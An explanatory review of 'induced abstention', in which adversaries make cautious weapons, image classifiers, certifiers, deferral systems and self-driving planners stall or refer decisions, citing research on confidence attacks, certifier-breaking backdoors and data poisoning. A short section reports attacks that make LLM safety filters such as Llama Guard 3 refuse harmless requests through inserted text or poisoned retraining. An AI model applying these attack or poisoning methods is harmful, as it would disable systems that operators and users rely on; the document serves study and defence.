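# Deliberately triggering abstention in cautious automated weapons and sensors

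## What does it mean for a weapon or sensor to abstain?

Some automated weapons and sensors abstain when they cannot identify what is in front of them with enough confidence. They stop, slow down, or pass the question to a person. Designers build in this caution to prevent mistakes, and the law of armed conflict also imposes a duty to hold back in certain cases of doubt. An adversary can exploit the caution by deliberately supplying inputs that look doubtful, so that the machine does nothing useful or its operators face more questions than they can answer. This is called induced abstention.

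Suppose an armed drone is searching a road for enemy armour. Its camera picks up a tracked vehicle half under a tarpaulin, and its classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) puts the probability of "enemy armoured vehicle" at 80 per cent, with most of the remainder on "farm machinery". The drone can strike, move on, or send the picture to an operator and wait. If its designers decided that 80 per cent is too low to act on, it sends the picture and waits. Anyone on the ground who knows this could use a tarpaulin to try to delay a strike.

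A system abstains when it does not decide or act on an input because its confidence is too low. The threshold is the level of confidence below which it abstains, though in radar the same word means the signal level above which the set declares a detection. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system makes its own decision. For example, a drone that encounters 100 vehicles and makes its own decision about 90 of them has a coverage of 90 per cent. The fallback is whatever happens after an abstention. A fallback that passes the input to a human operator for a decision is called a referral.

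### Two sources of doubt

Computer scientists have studied abstention for decades under the name "reject option". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the standard description of a cautious model. A predictor produces an answer, and a rejector determines whether the model outputs that answer or returns no answer.

The survey distinguishes two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity means that the model cannot tell the categories apart for a given input, as with the vehicle under the tarpaulin. Novelty means that the input is unlike the data on which the model was trained (out of distribution), such as a vehicle of a type that never appeared in the training pictures. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes of novelty, including gaps in the training set, broken sensors, gradual change in the world, and artificial examples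 constructed to mislead the classifier. The rejector outputs a score that does not identify the cause, so a broken sensor and a deliberately misleading input can produce the same low score.

The kind of uncertainty a machine can detect depends on how its model works. Most ordinary classifiers learn only the boundaries between categories. Their confidence scores can flag ambiguous inputs but do not measure whether an input resembles the training data, so a classifier can assign high confidence to an object unlike anything it was trained on. Models that learn how the training data are distributed can detect unfamiliar inputs but generally cannot tell which familiar ones are ambiguous. Some statistical models can do both, though Hendrickx and colleagues note that they are hard to fit when the inputs have many features, as camera images do.

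An attacker needs an input that falls between categories to trigger a rejector that uses the classifier's own confidence, but only an unfamiliar input to trigger a separate novelty filter. Such a filter often runs before the predictor and shares no information with it, so it can reject an input that the predictor would have classified correctly.

A model that abstains unless it is confident normally makes fewer mistakes on the answers it gives, but it gives fewer answers. Engineers plot accuracy against coverage, the share of inputs the model answers, to choose an operating point between almost always answering and almost never answering, since both extremes are useless in practice. This method assumes that the test data behind the plot resemble what the system will meet in use. An adversary who manufactures doubtful inputs breaks that assumption, so 90 per cent coverage on a test range is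 weak evidence of coverage under attack.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) gave the classic answer to where the threshold should lie, while working on machines that read printed characters on documents such as cheques. He treated recognition as a problem of minimising expected loss, given the loss that somebody has assigned in advance to each outcome.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let p be the probability that the machine's best answer is right. Acting on a right answer costs nothing and acting on a wrong one costs C, so acting costs (1 − p) × C on average. Abstaining costs c, whatever the truth turns out to be. Acting is therefore the better choice when

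(1 − p) × C ≤ c, which rearranges to p ≥ 1 − c/C.

Suppose a wrong strike carries a loss of 100 units and asking the operator carries a loss of 5. The drone then strikes only if its confidence is above 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. At a confidence of 0.80, the expected loss is 20 for striking and 5 for asking, so the drone asks. At 0.97, the expected loss for striking is 3, so it strikes. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the usual textbook form of this rule, in which a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, abstaining carries a loss of c, and the machine abstains whenever its highest class probability is at most 1 − c.

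The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties. If the penalty is 1,000 for a wrong strike and still 5 for a question, the threshold rises to 0.995. If abstention has no penalty, the threshold is 1 and the machine acts only when it is certain. Heinzler (2025) makes a related point in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, which is that without some penalty for abstention, a system can trivially avoid errors by abstaining every time.

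The drone can also pass on without striking or asking, and that can be a mistake too. With two categories, the rule produces a range of probabilities in which the machine abstains. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for abstaining. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. With the drone's figures, and the same penalty of 100 for either mistake, the range runs from 0.05 to 0.95. If the penalty for overlooking an enemy vehicle is only 20, the drone can pass on whenever the probability of a target is below 0.25 (because 0.25 × 20 = 5, the penalty for asking). The range then shrinks to 0.25 to 0.95, which is still most of the scale. The more a designer fears a wrong strike relative to the nuisance of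 a question, the wider the range becomes, and the more room an adversary has to place something inside it.

The same 2020 paper observes that the rule depends only on which side of the line the probability falls. It presents this as an advantage, because a machine can then follow the rule without estimating probabilities precisely. But it also means that an attacker only has to move the probability across the line. An under-confidence attack changes an input to raise the system's uncertainty, whether or not the system's answer changes. Against the drone, an attack that lowers the confidence from 0.97 to 0.94 has the same effect as one that lowers it to 0.50.

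Chow's rule is still the standard. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses it to define optimal rejection, and restates it as a test of how far the model's estimated probabilities lie from the true ones. But *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact knowledge of the true probabilities, "which is impossible in practice", and that the costs are usually unknown as well.

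In peaceful use the objection is less damaging than it sounds. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a threshold works tolerably if the confidence scores fall on the correct side of it, and often it is enough that they rank inputs in the right order. An under-confidence attack targets this weaker requirement. If the vehicle is a tank and the classifier would have been right, the drone incurs a penalty of 5 for asking a question that prevented no mistake. The rule has no term for this, and treats the confidence score as reliable and c as fixed.

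### What follows an abstention

The cost c measures what is lost by using the fallback, and fallbacks differ a good deal. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) offers the most useful way to sort them. The paper is about certifiers, programs that try to prove that no small change to an input could have altered a classifier's answer. When the proof fails, the system abstains. The paper's argument about what happens next applies to any kind of abstention. Time and money are limited in practically every real system, so the fallback has to give up either quality (the paper uses the security term "integrity") or availability.

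Fallbacks that give up quality let the system keep answering. It may switch to a simpler but sturdier model, to hand-written rules, or, at the extreme, to a fixed answer that does not depend on the input. For example, a drone may stop trying to identify vehicle types and decide on size and heat alone. Fallbacks that give up availability delay or withhold answers to protect their quality. A login system refuses access, a self-driving car stops, a program runs a slower and more exact check, or an operator looks at the picture. Holding fire, slowing down and referral also give up availability.

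Lorenz and colleagues attach a formula to each group. Write a for the abstention rate, the share of inputs on which the system abstains, so that coverage is 1 − a. Then:

- total utility = (1 − a) × model utility + a × fallback utility
- total cost = model cost + a × fallback cost

The second formula includes the model's full running time, because the model always runs first, and adds the fallback's time. For referral, Lorenz and colleagues put an automated prediction at a few milliseconds and a human one at seconds or more, about a thousand times as long.

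To illustrate the formulas with invented figures, assume that the model has a utility of 0.95 and a cruder substitute has a utility of 0.60. Separately, assume that the model takes 0.01 seconds per input and an operator takes 10 seconds.

| Abstention rate a | Coverage | Total utility with the cruder substitute | Average seconds per input with referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.93 | 0.51 |
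| 0.50 | 50% | 0.78 | 5.01 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.64 | 9.01 |

An enemy who raises the abstention rate a from 0.05 to 0.90 cuts the first system's utility by about a third. The utility cannot fall below 0.60, the utility of the substitute, so a designer can limit the damage in advance by building a better substitute. In the second system, the same change increases the average time per input nearly eighteenfold. The real limit there is the operator, who can answer six questions a minute. If twenty vehicles a minute pass the camera, the operator receives one question a minute at an abstention rate of 0.05 and ten at a rate of 0.50. Lorenz and colleagues liken the result to an older kind of attack on computers, in which the attacker keeps supplying inputs that trigger the most demanding computation until the machine overloads.

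The paper gives two hypothetical civilian examples. In one, an inconspicuous sticker on a traffic sign prevents a self-driving car from reading the sign reliably, and the driver has to take over. In the other, an app store scans submissions for malware and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. An attacker plants code that makes many apps look doubtful, the reviewers fall behind, and updates stop. The paper also reports laboratory experiments in which triggers were hidden in a classifier during training, but its formulas only keep track of the quantities involved and are not based on measurements.

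The first formula also assumes that the model's utility stays constant as a rises. When doubt arises naturally, the model abstains mostly on hard inputs and does better on the rest. An enemy, however, has no reason to spend effort making hard inputs harder. If it makes the model abstain on clear cases instead, the remaining inputs are harder on average, and total utility can drop faster than the table shows.

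One branch of learning theory counts abstentions differently. Heinzler, following earlier work by Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty, analyses a learner that is penalised for abstaining on ordinary inputs but not on those that an adversary has injected. The adversary may inject as many inputs as it likes, so if every abstention were penalised, the total penalty would have no upper limit. That convention is sensible for proving theorems about learning, but it leaves out what matters for a weapon, which is that the losses from abstaining on injected inputs can grow without limit. A drone that circles over a doubtful vehicle burns fuel whoever put the vehicle there.

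### Wrong answers, wasted fire and doubt

An adversary may try to deceive an armed drone into misclassifying a target, wasting a missile or abstaining. In the first case, the classifier labels a tank as a lorry and the drone passes on. In the second, the drone fires at a believable false target, such as an inflatable tank. Both require the machine's confidence to fall outside the band of doubt, on the wrong side, whereas abstention requires it to fall inside. Raising the strike threshold therefore makes decoys less likely to draw fire but makes abstention easier to cause.

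Researchers of military deception made a similar distinction long before image classifiers existed. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) distinguish misleading deception, which makes one wrong alternative look attractive, from ambiguity-increasing deception, which leaves the target unsure what to believe, in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study done at the US Naval Postgraduate School for the Central Intelligence Agency. Their example of misleading deception is the German attack on the Soviet Union in 1941. German planners passed off the build-up on the border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain, and exploited Stalin's belief that an ultimatum would come before any attack. Their example of ambiguity-increasing deception is the Allied plan Bodyguard of 1944, which threatened landings from Scandinavia to the eastern Mediterranean and helped to keep German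 divisions in Norway and the Balkans, away from Normandy. They describe how a target facing such ambiguity delays while it waits for better information and spreads its resources thinly across every contingency. The US Army still teaches the distinction. A 2019 Army manual, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *military deception*, lists delay and "operational paralysis" as expected effects of ambiguity-increasing deception.

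Daniel and colleagues add a condition. To create ambiguity, a lie has to be plausible enough, and matter enough to the target's well-being, that the target cannot ignore it. Chow's rule contains a rough counterpart of both requirements. An object that scores below the lower edge of the band is not plausible as a target, and the drone passes it by without asking anyone. And if mistakes are cheap relative to questions, the band closes and the machine acts regardless. (A novelty filter is an exception to the first requirement, since an object can trip it by resembling nothing at all.)

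In practice the two variants overlap. Daniel and Herbig found that a plan to mislead often ends up only confusing the target, when the target resists or postpones the conclusion the deceiver intended. Against a machine that abstains, a disguise that only confuses can still help. Suppose a crew disguises a tank as a lorry and the classifier still gives "tank" a probability of 0.60. A drone that had to choose the likelier answer would strike, but a cautious one sends a question, which gives the crew some time even though the disguise failed.

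All this historical evidence concerns human commanders and mostly whole campaigns, although Daniel and Herbig believed that most of their conclusions also hold for small engagements. A commander can decide to run a risk because waiting has become dangerous, whereas a machine with a fixed threshold responds the same way every time. That ought to make the machine easier to stall, but this is an inference, and we cannot confirm it from the history.

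Their test of success does apply to induced abstention. A deception has to change what the target believes, then what the target does, and the deceiver has to benefit as a result. They complain that people often declare success at the first step. For induced abstention, the steps would be a lower confidence score, an abstention, and a convoy that gets through because of it. A laboratory experiment can usually show the first two.

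Even with full records, the last step may be hard to establish. Daniel and Herbig ask whether the target of an ambiguity-increasing deception would have delayed anyway because of its existing uncertainty, and they conclude that "one cannot know for sure". Similarly, Heinzler's learner cannot calculate how much of its abstention was an error, because nobody reveals which inputs were hostile. An operator with a log full of abstentions has the same difficulty telling an attack from bad weather.

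## How can an enemy make a classifier unsure without making it wrong?

To make a classifier abstain on a tank it recognises correctly, an enemy has to push the classifier's confidence below the threshold while keeping "tank" as the most likely answer. Researchers have published several ways of doing this since 2021. All the results below come from laboratories, and most come from altering image files directly, without a camera or physical object.

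### Moving a picture towards the boundary

An image classifier computes a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, a step known as softmax. With two categories, the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If "tank" scores m points more than "lorry", then

p(tank) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

A gap of 3.48 gives a probability of 0.97. The decision boundary is at a gap of zero, where the probability is 0.50, and beyond it the label changes to "lorry".

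Suppose, as before, that the drone strikes only above 0.95, which corresponds to a gap of 2.94. To cause an abstention, an enemy has to remove only 0.54 points from the current gap, less than a sixth of the full 3.48 they would have to remove to get the wrong label. At a less cautious threshold of 0.90, they would have to remove 1.28 points to cause an abstention.

The attacker shrinks the gap by changing pixels. A standard calculation, the gradient, shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the confidence. Changing one pixel makes almost no difference, but a typical input picture contains more than 100,000 pixel values, and tiny changes that each lower the confidence add up.

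Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built an attack on this principle and called it ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). For a picture that the classifier gets right, it works like this:

1. Ask the classifier for its label.
2. Compute the gradient of the confidence in that label.
3. Shift every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that lowers the confidence.
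4. Check the label again. If it has not changed, keep the altered picture. If it has, halve the shift and try again, up to 15 times, and give up on the picture if nothing works.

When the classifier gets a picture wrong, ACE instead raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. A user who trusts only the most confident answers then receives more errors, while anyone monitoring the model's overall accuracy sees nothing unusual. In one of the paper's examples, the altered model was more confident that a pair of binoculars was a tank than that an actual tank was one.

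Galil and El-Yaniv tested five networks on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories. In the version of the test that was harder for the attacker, it could see only the target model's labels and computed gradients on ten stand-in models instead. The table gives the error rate among the answers the model still gives, averaged over every level of coverage. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

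| Network | Accuracy, before and after | Average error, no attack | Maximum shift 0.005 | Maximum shift 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 6.7% | 21.0% | 36.0% |
| VGG16 | 73.5% | 8.1% | 20.8% | 29.8% |

ResNet50 did worst, probably because the stand-ins were also ResNet50s. When the attacker had full access to EfficientNetB0, a shift of 0.005 made the model wrong on almost all of the 20 per cent of answers it was most confident about. That shift is little more than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

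More elaborate ways of measuring uncertainty, such as averaging several separately trained networks, helped only a little. For an average of five ResNet50s, the same error measure rose from 6.4 to 18.2 per cent when the stand-ins were other kinds of network, and to 27.9 per cent when they were ResNet50s. Larger groups resisted the attack better. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network that learns during training when to abstain. With full access, they raised the error rate among one version's accepted answers from 0.67 to 8.29 per cent. Attacking the ordinary softmax score did slightly more damage than attacking the part of the network that decides whether to abstain.

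These figures mix two effects, since ACE lowers confidence in right answers, which causes abstention, and raises confidence in wrong ones, which does not. The error measure also depends only on the order of the scores, so we can't use it to calculate how many correct answers would have dropped below a fixed threshold such as 0.95. ACE is good evidence that small changes can distort confidence without changing labels, but weaker evidence of how much coverage would fall.

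Galil and El-Yaniv note one practical weakness of the attack, that the attacker has to know each picture's true label to decide whether to raise or lower the classifier's confidence. This is an obstacle for someone attacking thousands of strangers' pictures, but it would hardly trouble a tank crew, who know what they are driving and want the confidence to go down in every case.

### Raising doubt without knowing the answer

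Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) named the under-confidence attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. Its purpose is to make operators or later stages of the system treat every prediction as unreliable and disregard the output. The researchers built only the opposite attack, which makes a model overconfident.

A working version followed in a second paper. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, had the attacker aim for a completely flat answer. With k categories, the attacker searches for the pixel changes that minimise

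−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k,

which is smallest when every category has the same probability, 1/k. The search takes 150 small steps and never moves a pixel value by more than a fixed budget. It does not use the true label. It does not protect the predicted label either, so the answer may change along the way. Ledda and colleagues give the example of an attacker with no medical knowledge who raises the uncertainty on every patient's data until a hospital is swamped with unnecessary tests.

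They ran the attack on 23 models from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers that developers have hardened against manipulation. Fifteen sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories, and eight used ImageNet. The attack could change pixel brightness by up to 8 levels out of 255 for the first group and 4 for the second. They used 8,000 pictures for each group.

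Uncertainty here means entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one category and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The maximum is about 2.3 for ten categories and 6.9 for a thousand. Ledda and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could produce for each picture. On CIFAR-10, the average gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 across models, or roughly 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum. They discount a smaller gap for one model because its structure interferes with the gradients the attack relies on. On ImageNet, the average gap ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, or about 20 to 33 per cent of the maximum.

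In several of the CIFAR-10 models, the attack raised entropy to around 1.6 on some pictures but left it near 0.1 on others. An enemy facing such a model could make it much less certain about some pictures but hardly less certain about others.

### Does adversarial training help?

All 23 models had gone through adversarial training, the main defence against manipulated inputs. In this training, developers repeatedly alter pictures to fool the model and train it to label them correctly. Ledda and colleagues argue that this also protects the model's confidence. With two categories, uncertainty peaks at the decision boundary, so preventing an attacker from reaching the boundary also keeps uncertainty below its maximum.

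That is true of the maximum, but the drone's threshold is well short of it. Even if an attacker could never change a model's label, they might still be able to lower its confidence from 0.97 to 0.90.

There is also a price. Ledda and colleagues derive it for two categories, assuming unlimited data and a training process that has settled. Let z be the true probability of "tank" and β the distance by which an attacker can move the model's probability. An ordinary model learns to report z. An adversarially trained one learns to report

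z − β × (2z − 1).

With z = 0.97 and β = 0.10, the classifier outputs 0.876. The drone would then query its operator about a tank that nobody had tampered with.

In the experiments, the CIFAR-10 model that best resisted label changes was right about 93 per cent of the time on clean pictures, but its confidence was on average 27 points too low. Under attack, the gap grew to 34 points. Before any attack, the entropies of this model and three similar ones lay between about 0.6 and 1.8. With ten categories, a prediction with 0.95 confidence has an entropy of at most 0.31, so a confidence threshold of 0.95 would make these models abstain on practically every clean picture.

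A defender can correct for this by lowering the threshold or rescaling the scores. But rescaling also magnifies the attacker's effect, so a small change in entropy is less reassuring when all of the model's scores fall within a narrow band.

This may partly explain why researchers disagree about the defence. Galil and El-Yaniv tried ACE on an adversarially trained model and concluded that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection. Ledda and colleagues concluded that existing hardened models protect well enough without a special defence. Galil and El-Yaniv measured whether right answers still ranked above wrong ones, while Ledda and colleagues mainly measured how far the scores moved. The 2024 paper also compares hardened models only with one another, so it cannot show how much of the steadiness came from the training.

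*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) supports the sceptics on ranking. It compared many adversarial training methods under the same conditions and found that several led models to give fewer wrong answers under attack but made them worse at ranking their answers by reliability, and so at identifying the wrong ones.

Their remedy is evidential adversarial training. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each category instead of a plain score. The method adds 1 to each amount and divides by the total to get a probability, so a network with little evidence is automatically unsure. With two categories, 18 units of evidence for "tank" and none for "lorry" become 19 and 1, which gives "tank" a probability of 0.95. With only 2 units for "tank" and none for "lorry", the amounts become 3 and 1, and the probability is 0.75.

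During training, an artificial attacker distorts these amounts as much as it can, and the method penalises the network for the distortion. Sournac and colleagues measure the distortion on a logarithmic scale and prove that if no amount moves by more than ρ, no category's probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2ρ). When the drone's confidence is 0.97, the alternatives share 0.03. If ρ is at most 0.25, their share cannot grow beyond 0.03 × e^0.5, or 0.0495, so the confidence stays above 0.95 and the attacker fails to cause an abstention. However, training only discourages distortion on the pictures it uses, and does not guarantee any particular ρ on a new picture.

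Sournac and colleagues report that the method improves on earlier ones in both robustness and uncertainty, with no extra computing. Their main comparison uses clean pictures and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that try to change the label, so it gives little direct evidence about an enemy who wants abstention. Their goal is still relevant, because they want a model under attack to minimise errors while keeping coverage above a set level.

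Preventing wrong answers can conflict with preventing unnecessary abstention. Sournac and colleagues describe the method as pushing attacked pictures into the region where the model rejects them, which helps against an enemy who wants a wrong answer. If the enemy wants the drone to hold back, the method helps only if the model still accepts the attacked pictures that it classifies correctly.

Ledda and colleagues describe two defences by Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) that are designed specifically for confidence scores. One is to train on pictures whose confidence an attacker has already distorted, and the other is to move low scores up into a higher range afterwards.

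### Making a proof fail

A system that uses a certifier abstains unless the certifier can prove that changing each pixel by up to a small set amount would not alter the label. Checking every such picture exactly is feasible only for small networks, so the certifiers that Lorenz and colleagues attacked use a simpler method. They start with the range of values each pixel could have, calculate upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs layer by layer, and compare the bounds on the final scores. If "tank" must score at least 4.1 and "lorry" can score at most 3.2, the proof succeeds. If "tank" might score as little as 2.9 and "lorry" as much as 3.4, it fails.

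A failed proof can mean that a dangerous alteration exists, or only that the bounds were too loose. The certifier cannot distinguish these cases or rule out that someone has already altered the image, so it has to abstain even when the classifier's answer is correct.

The attack by Lorenz and colleagues uses a backdoor, a hidden reaction that someone builds into a model during training and later triggers with a particular mark. They used a white square of four by four pixels in the top left corner. Their backdoor makes the proof fail, whereas earlier ones made the model give a chosen wrong answer.

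In the direct version, the attacker controls the training, for example as the supplier of a finished model. The attacker rewards the model for accurate and provable answers on normal pictures, and penalises it whenever a proof succeeds on a marked one. The penalty disappears once the upper bound on one rival category's score reaches the lower bound on the correct category's score, so the attacker distorts the scores no further than needed to make the proof fail. An optional term also rewards correct labels on marked pictures.

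In the indirect version, the attacker can only slip extra pictures into somebody else's training data. These pictures carry the mark and random labels. Since the mark appears with every possible label, the model cannot learn to link it to any one of them, so the scores end up close together and the proofs fail.

Lorenz and colleagues tested this mainly on handwritten digits. The direct attack with the extra term came closest to causing doubt without error. Accuracy on marked pictures stayed at 98.6 per cent, but the share of answers the certifier could prove fell by 95 percentage points to zero at the widest pixel limit (0.05), and by only 3 points at the narrowest (0.01). On unmarked pictures, accuracy did not change and the provable share fell by at most one point, so an ordinary evaluation would have found nothing wrong.

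The paper's abstract attributes the 95-point drop to adding 1 per cent of poisoned data, but in the detailed results the direct attack caused it. Poisoning had a somewhat smaller effect. In one series of tests, 0.5 per cent poison cut the provable share on marked pictures from 88.3 per cent to 8.9 per cent, and 1 per cent poison cut it to 3.5 per cent, a drop of about 85 points. Accuracy on unmarked digits held steady, and the provable share on them fell by at most 6 points across the main experiments.

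Poisoning also made the classifier wrong. Accuracy on marked digits fell to about 30 per cent with two of the three training methods and to about 9 per cent with the third, which trains for provable answers. With that third method, the certifier could still prove most answers on marked pictures at wide pixel limits, although most of the answers were wrong. A certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, so a wrong answer that the model has learned firmly can still be certified.

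The effect was smaller on photographs of German traffic signs. With the same provable training, 1 per cent poison cut the provable share on marked signs from 83.0 to 40.8 per cent. At the same pixel limit, the share fell from 20 to 10 per cent in a larger network, where the certifier already failed on four out of five clean pictures. Certifiers of this type work poorly on large networks, and a system that abstains that often has little coverage for an enemy to remove.

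The three defences that Lorenz and colleagues tried were designed for ordinary backdoors:

- **Fine-pruning** removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean pictures, in the hope of removing the backdoor with them. After the researchers removed three quarters of the neurons in one layer, the provable share on marked digits rose from 15.6 to 38.0 per cent and accuracy from 29.3 to 63.6 per cent. The figures for clean digits were 90.8 and 97.8 per cent.
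- **Neural Cleanse** looks for a small change that sends every picture to the same label. It found nothing, because this backdoor has no preferred label.
- **Trojan network detection** looks for a mark that makes some scores jump much more than others. The scores all moved by similar amounts, and it found nothing either.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's whole workload, since an attacker can trigger it at will. They also suggest that researchers look for guarantees on how often an enemy can force a system to abstain. For a weapon, such guarantees would be more useful than another proof that its answers are stable.

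### Sending questions to the wrong expert

A fixed threshold is the simplest way to decide when to refer a question. Some systems learn when to refer instead, which is called learning to defer. In the common two-stage design, developers first train a model and choose several experts, who may be people or other programs. They then train a separate component, the rejector, to send each input to the model or expert likely to incur the lowest total penalty for mistakes and consultation.

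Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked only the rejector, which decides whether the model or an expert answers. In their setting the model and the experts still answer as if they had seen the clean input, so any loss of accuracy comes from sending the input to the wrong one. An untargeted attack changes the input so that the rejector doesn't send it to the best choice. A targeted attack makes the rejector send it to a particular expert, perhaps because that expert is weak, or because the attacker has an arrangement with a specialist who charges by the case. Against the drone, an enemy could use a targeted attack to send every picture to the operator.

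Their defence, SARD, trains the rejector with the usual penalty for bad choices plus a second penalty for the largest change an attacker can make to the differences between the rejector's scores. The table compares SARD with the best earlier method for each task and shows the worst result across all the attacks tried.

| Task | Measure | Earlier method, clean | Earlier method, attacked | SARD, clean | SARD, attacked |
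|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 100 categories | Accuracy | 72.8% | 13.4% | 67.0% | 49.8% |
| California house prices | Average error (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Finding objects in photographs | Detection score | 44.4 | 9.7 | 43.9 | 39.0 |

SARD recovers much of the loss in the first task and nearly all of it in the other two. It lowers clean accuracy by almost six points in the first task and by very little in the others. Montreuil and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training with their penalty leads towards the best possible rejector for a system under attack. The proof does not limit how many questions an enemy can send to one expert.

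For the small photographs, the researchers simulated experts who were right 94 per cent of the time on their assigned categories. In the other two tasks, the experts were trained models. Unlike people, these experts never tired or fell behind. The paper warns that an attacker could overwhelm an expert, but the tests measured only the quality of the answers. If a drone has one competent operator, sending that operator too many questions might not lower accuracy at all, but it would cause harmful delays.

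### Text filters that refuse too much

Chatbots have a similar weakness in the filters that refuse dangerous requests. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) made such filters reject harmless requests. They started from a text that the filter blocked, then repeatedly swapped and deleted fragments, keeping the versions that were short, looked innocent and still triggered a refusal. Adding about 30 characters to users' requests made Llama Guard 3, a filter published by Meta, block more than 97 per cent of them. The attacker needed the filter's internal parameters and a way to insert text into other people's requests, for instance by tampering with a template on the users' computers. Separately, Zhang and colleagues retrained ChatGPT models on 20 poisoned examples, which made them refuse 78 per cent of requests. These are not strictly under-confidence attacks,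 because the filter is wrong and need not be unsure, but the result for the user is the same, since a system that could have helped does nothing.

### What the attacker needs

| Attack | Access to the model or its training | What the attacker changes in use | Shown on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, full access | The whole model | Every pixel | Digital images |
| ACE, limited access | Only the labels it returns, plus stand-in models | Every pixel | Digital images |
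| Under-confidence attack (Ledda and colleagues) | The whole model | Every pixel | Digital images |
| Certifier backdoor, direct | Control of training | A small mark | Digital images |
| Certifier backdoor, indirect | Ability to add training data | A small mark | Digital images |
| Attack on learned deferral | The rejector, and the cost of each expert's answers | The input to the rejector | Digital images and house-price data |
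| Text filter, inserted text | The filter's parameters, or repeated queries | Part of the user's request | Text |
| Text filter, poisoned retraining | Ability to retrain the model | Nothing, or a trigger phrase | Text |

The last step is harder for an enemy on the ground than the table suggests. ACE and the attack by Ledda and colleagues calculate a separate change for every pixel of a single picture. A tank crew has no access to the drone's picture, and paint cannot reproduce such a pattern while the drone's distance and angle keep changing. The smallest shift in the black-box ACE tests, 0.0005, is about an eighth of one brightness level, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would normally erase it.

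The limited-access version of ACE at least removes the need to steal the model, provided that the enemy can query it or a captured copy. Backdoors, by contrast, require access months or years earlier, through a supplier or through training pictures collected from the internet, but in the field they need only a mark that the camera can see. Lorenz and colleagues added their own white square only to image files, but they cite other researchers who triggered ordinary backdoors with stickers on traffic signs and with special glasses.

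## Can ordinary objects stop a machine that recognises them correctly?

A self-driving car can detect every object around it correctly and still stay stopped because its decision rules are too cautious. An enemy may be able to exploit such a rule by putting a cardboard box in the right place, without altering any pixels. The evidence comes from simulators and civilian robotaxis, not from battlefields.

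Self-driving systems usually separate perception, which works out what is nearby and where, from planning, which chooses what to do. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for excessive caution in behavioural planning, the stage that decides whether to keep going, stop or change lane. In the systems they studied, programmers write this stage as explicit rules about distances and right of way.

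This is abstention only in a slightly loose sense, because the car identifies the boxes correctly. It holds back because its designers fixed a safety margin in advance, presumably to allow for errors in measuring and steering.

### Objects that should not matter

Wan and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot tamper with the car's software or sensors and can only add common things to the scene, such as boxes dumped beside the road, parked bicycles, pedestrians, or a car that the attacker drives. These must follow traffic rules and look harmless. Putting a box in front of the car does not count as an attack, because any sensible driver would stop for it.

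The researchers also wrote rules, called planning invariants, to judge when a stop is excessive. Each rule names a driving situation, conditions on the surrounding objects, and what the car should do as long as those conditions hold. On a single-lane road, for instance, the car should keep driving as long as static objects lie wholly outside the lane, other vehicles follow behind or keep to the opposite lane, and pedestrians stay off the road and show no intention of entering it. The conditions come from driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook, and the rules cover eight situations, including junctions, lane changes and parking.

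Their testing tool, PlanFuzz, searches for cases in which a planner breaks an invariant:

1. Take a moment from a simulated drive in which the planner behaves normally.
2. Add objects at random, and move any that break the conditions to a place where they don't.
3. Run the planner and measure how close it came to giving up.
4. Keep the arrangements that came closest, vary and recombine them, and repeat until the planner gives up or 100 rounds pass without progress.

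The measurement in step 3 guides the search, as the gradient does in an attack on a classifier. PlanFuzz gives the planner the true position and size of every object, so the results cannot be due to perception errors.

Wan and colleagues tested three open-source planners: those in versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Apollo, developed by the Chinese company Baidu, and one from Autoware. They found nine flaws. Seven can stop the car permanently, an eighth can keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and the ninth causes an emergency stop.

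| Situation | Planner | What the attacker adds | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop | Safety buffer |
| Changing lane | Apollo | A car following behind | No lane change, car may never arrive | Misjudged intention |
| Using the opposite lane to pass an obstacle | Apollo | A vehicle or object in front of the obstacle | Permanent stop | Misjudged intention |
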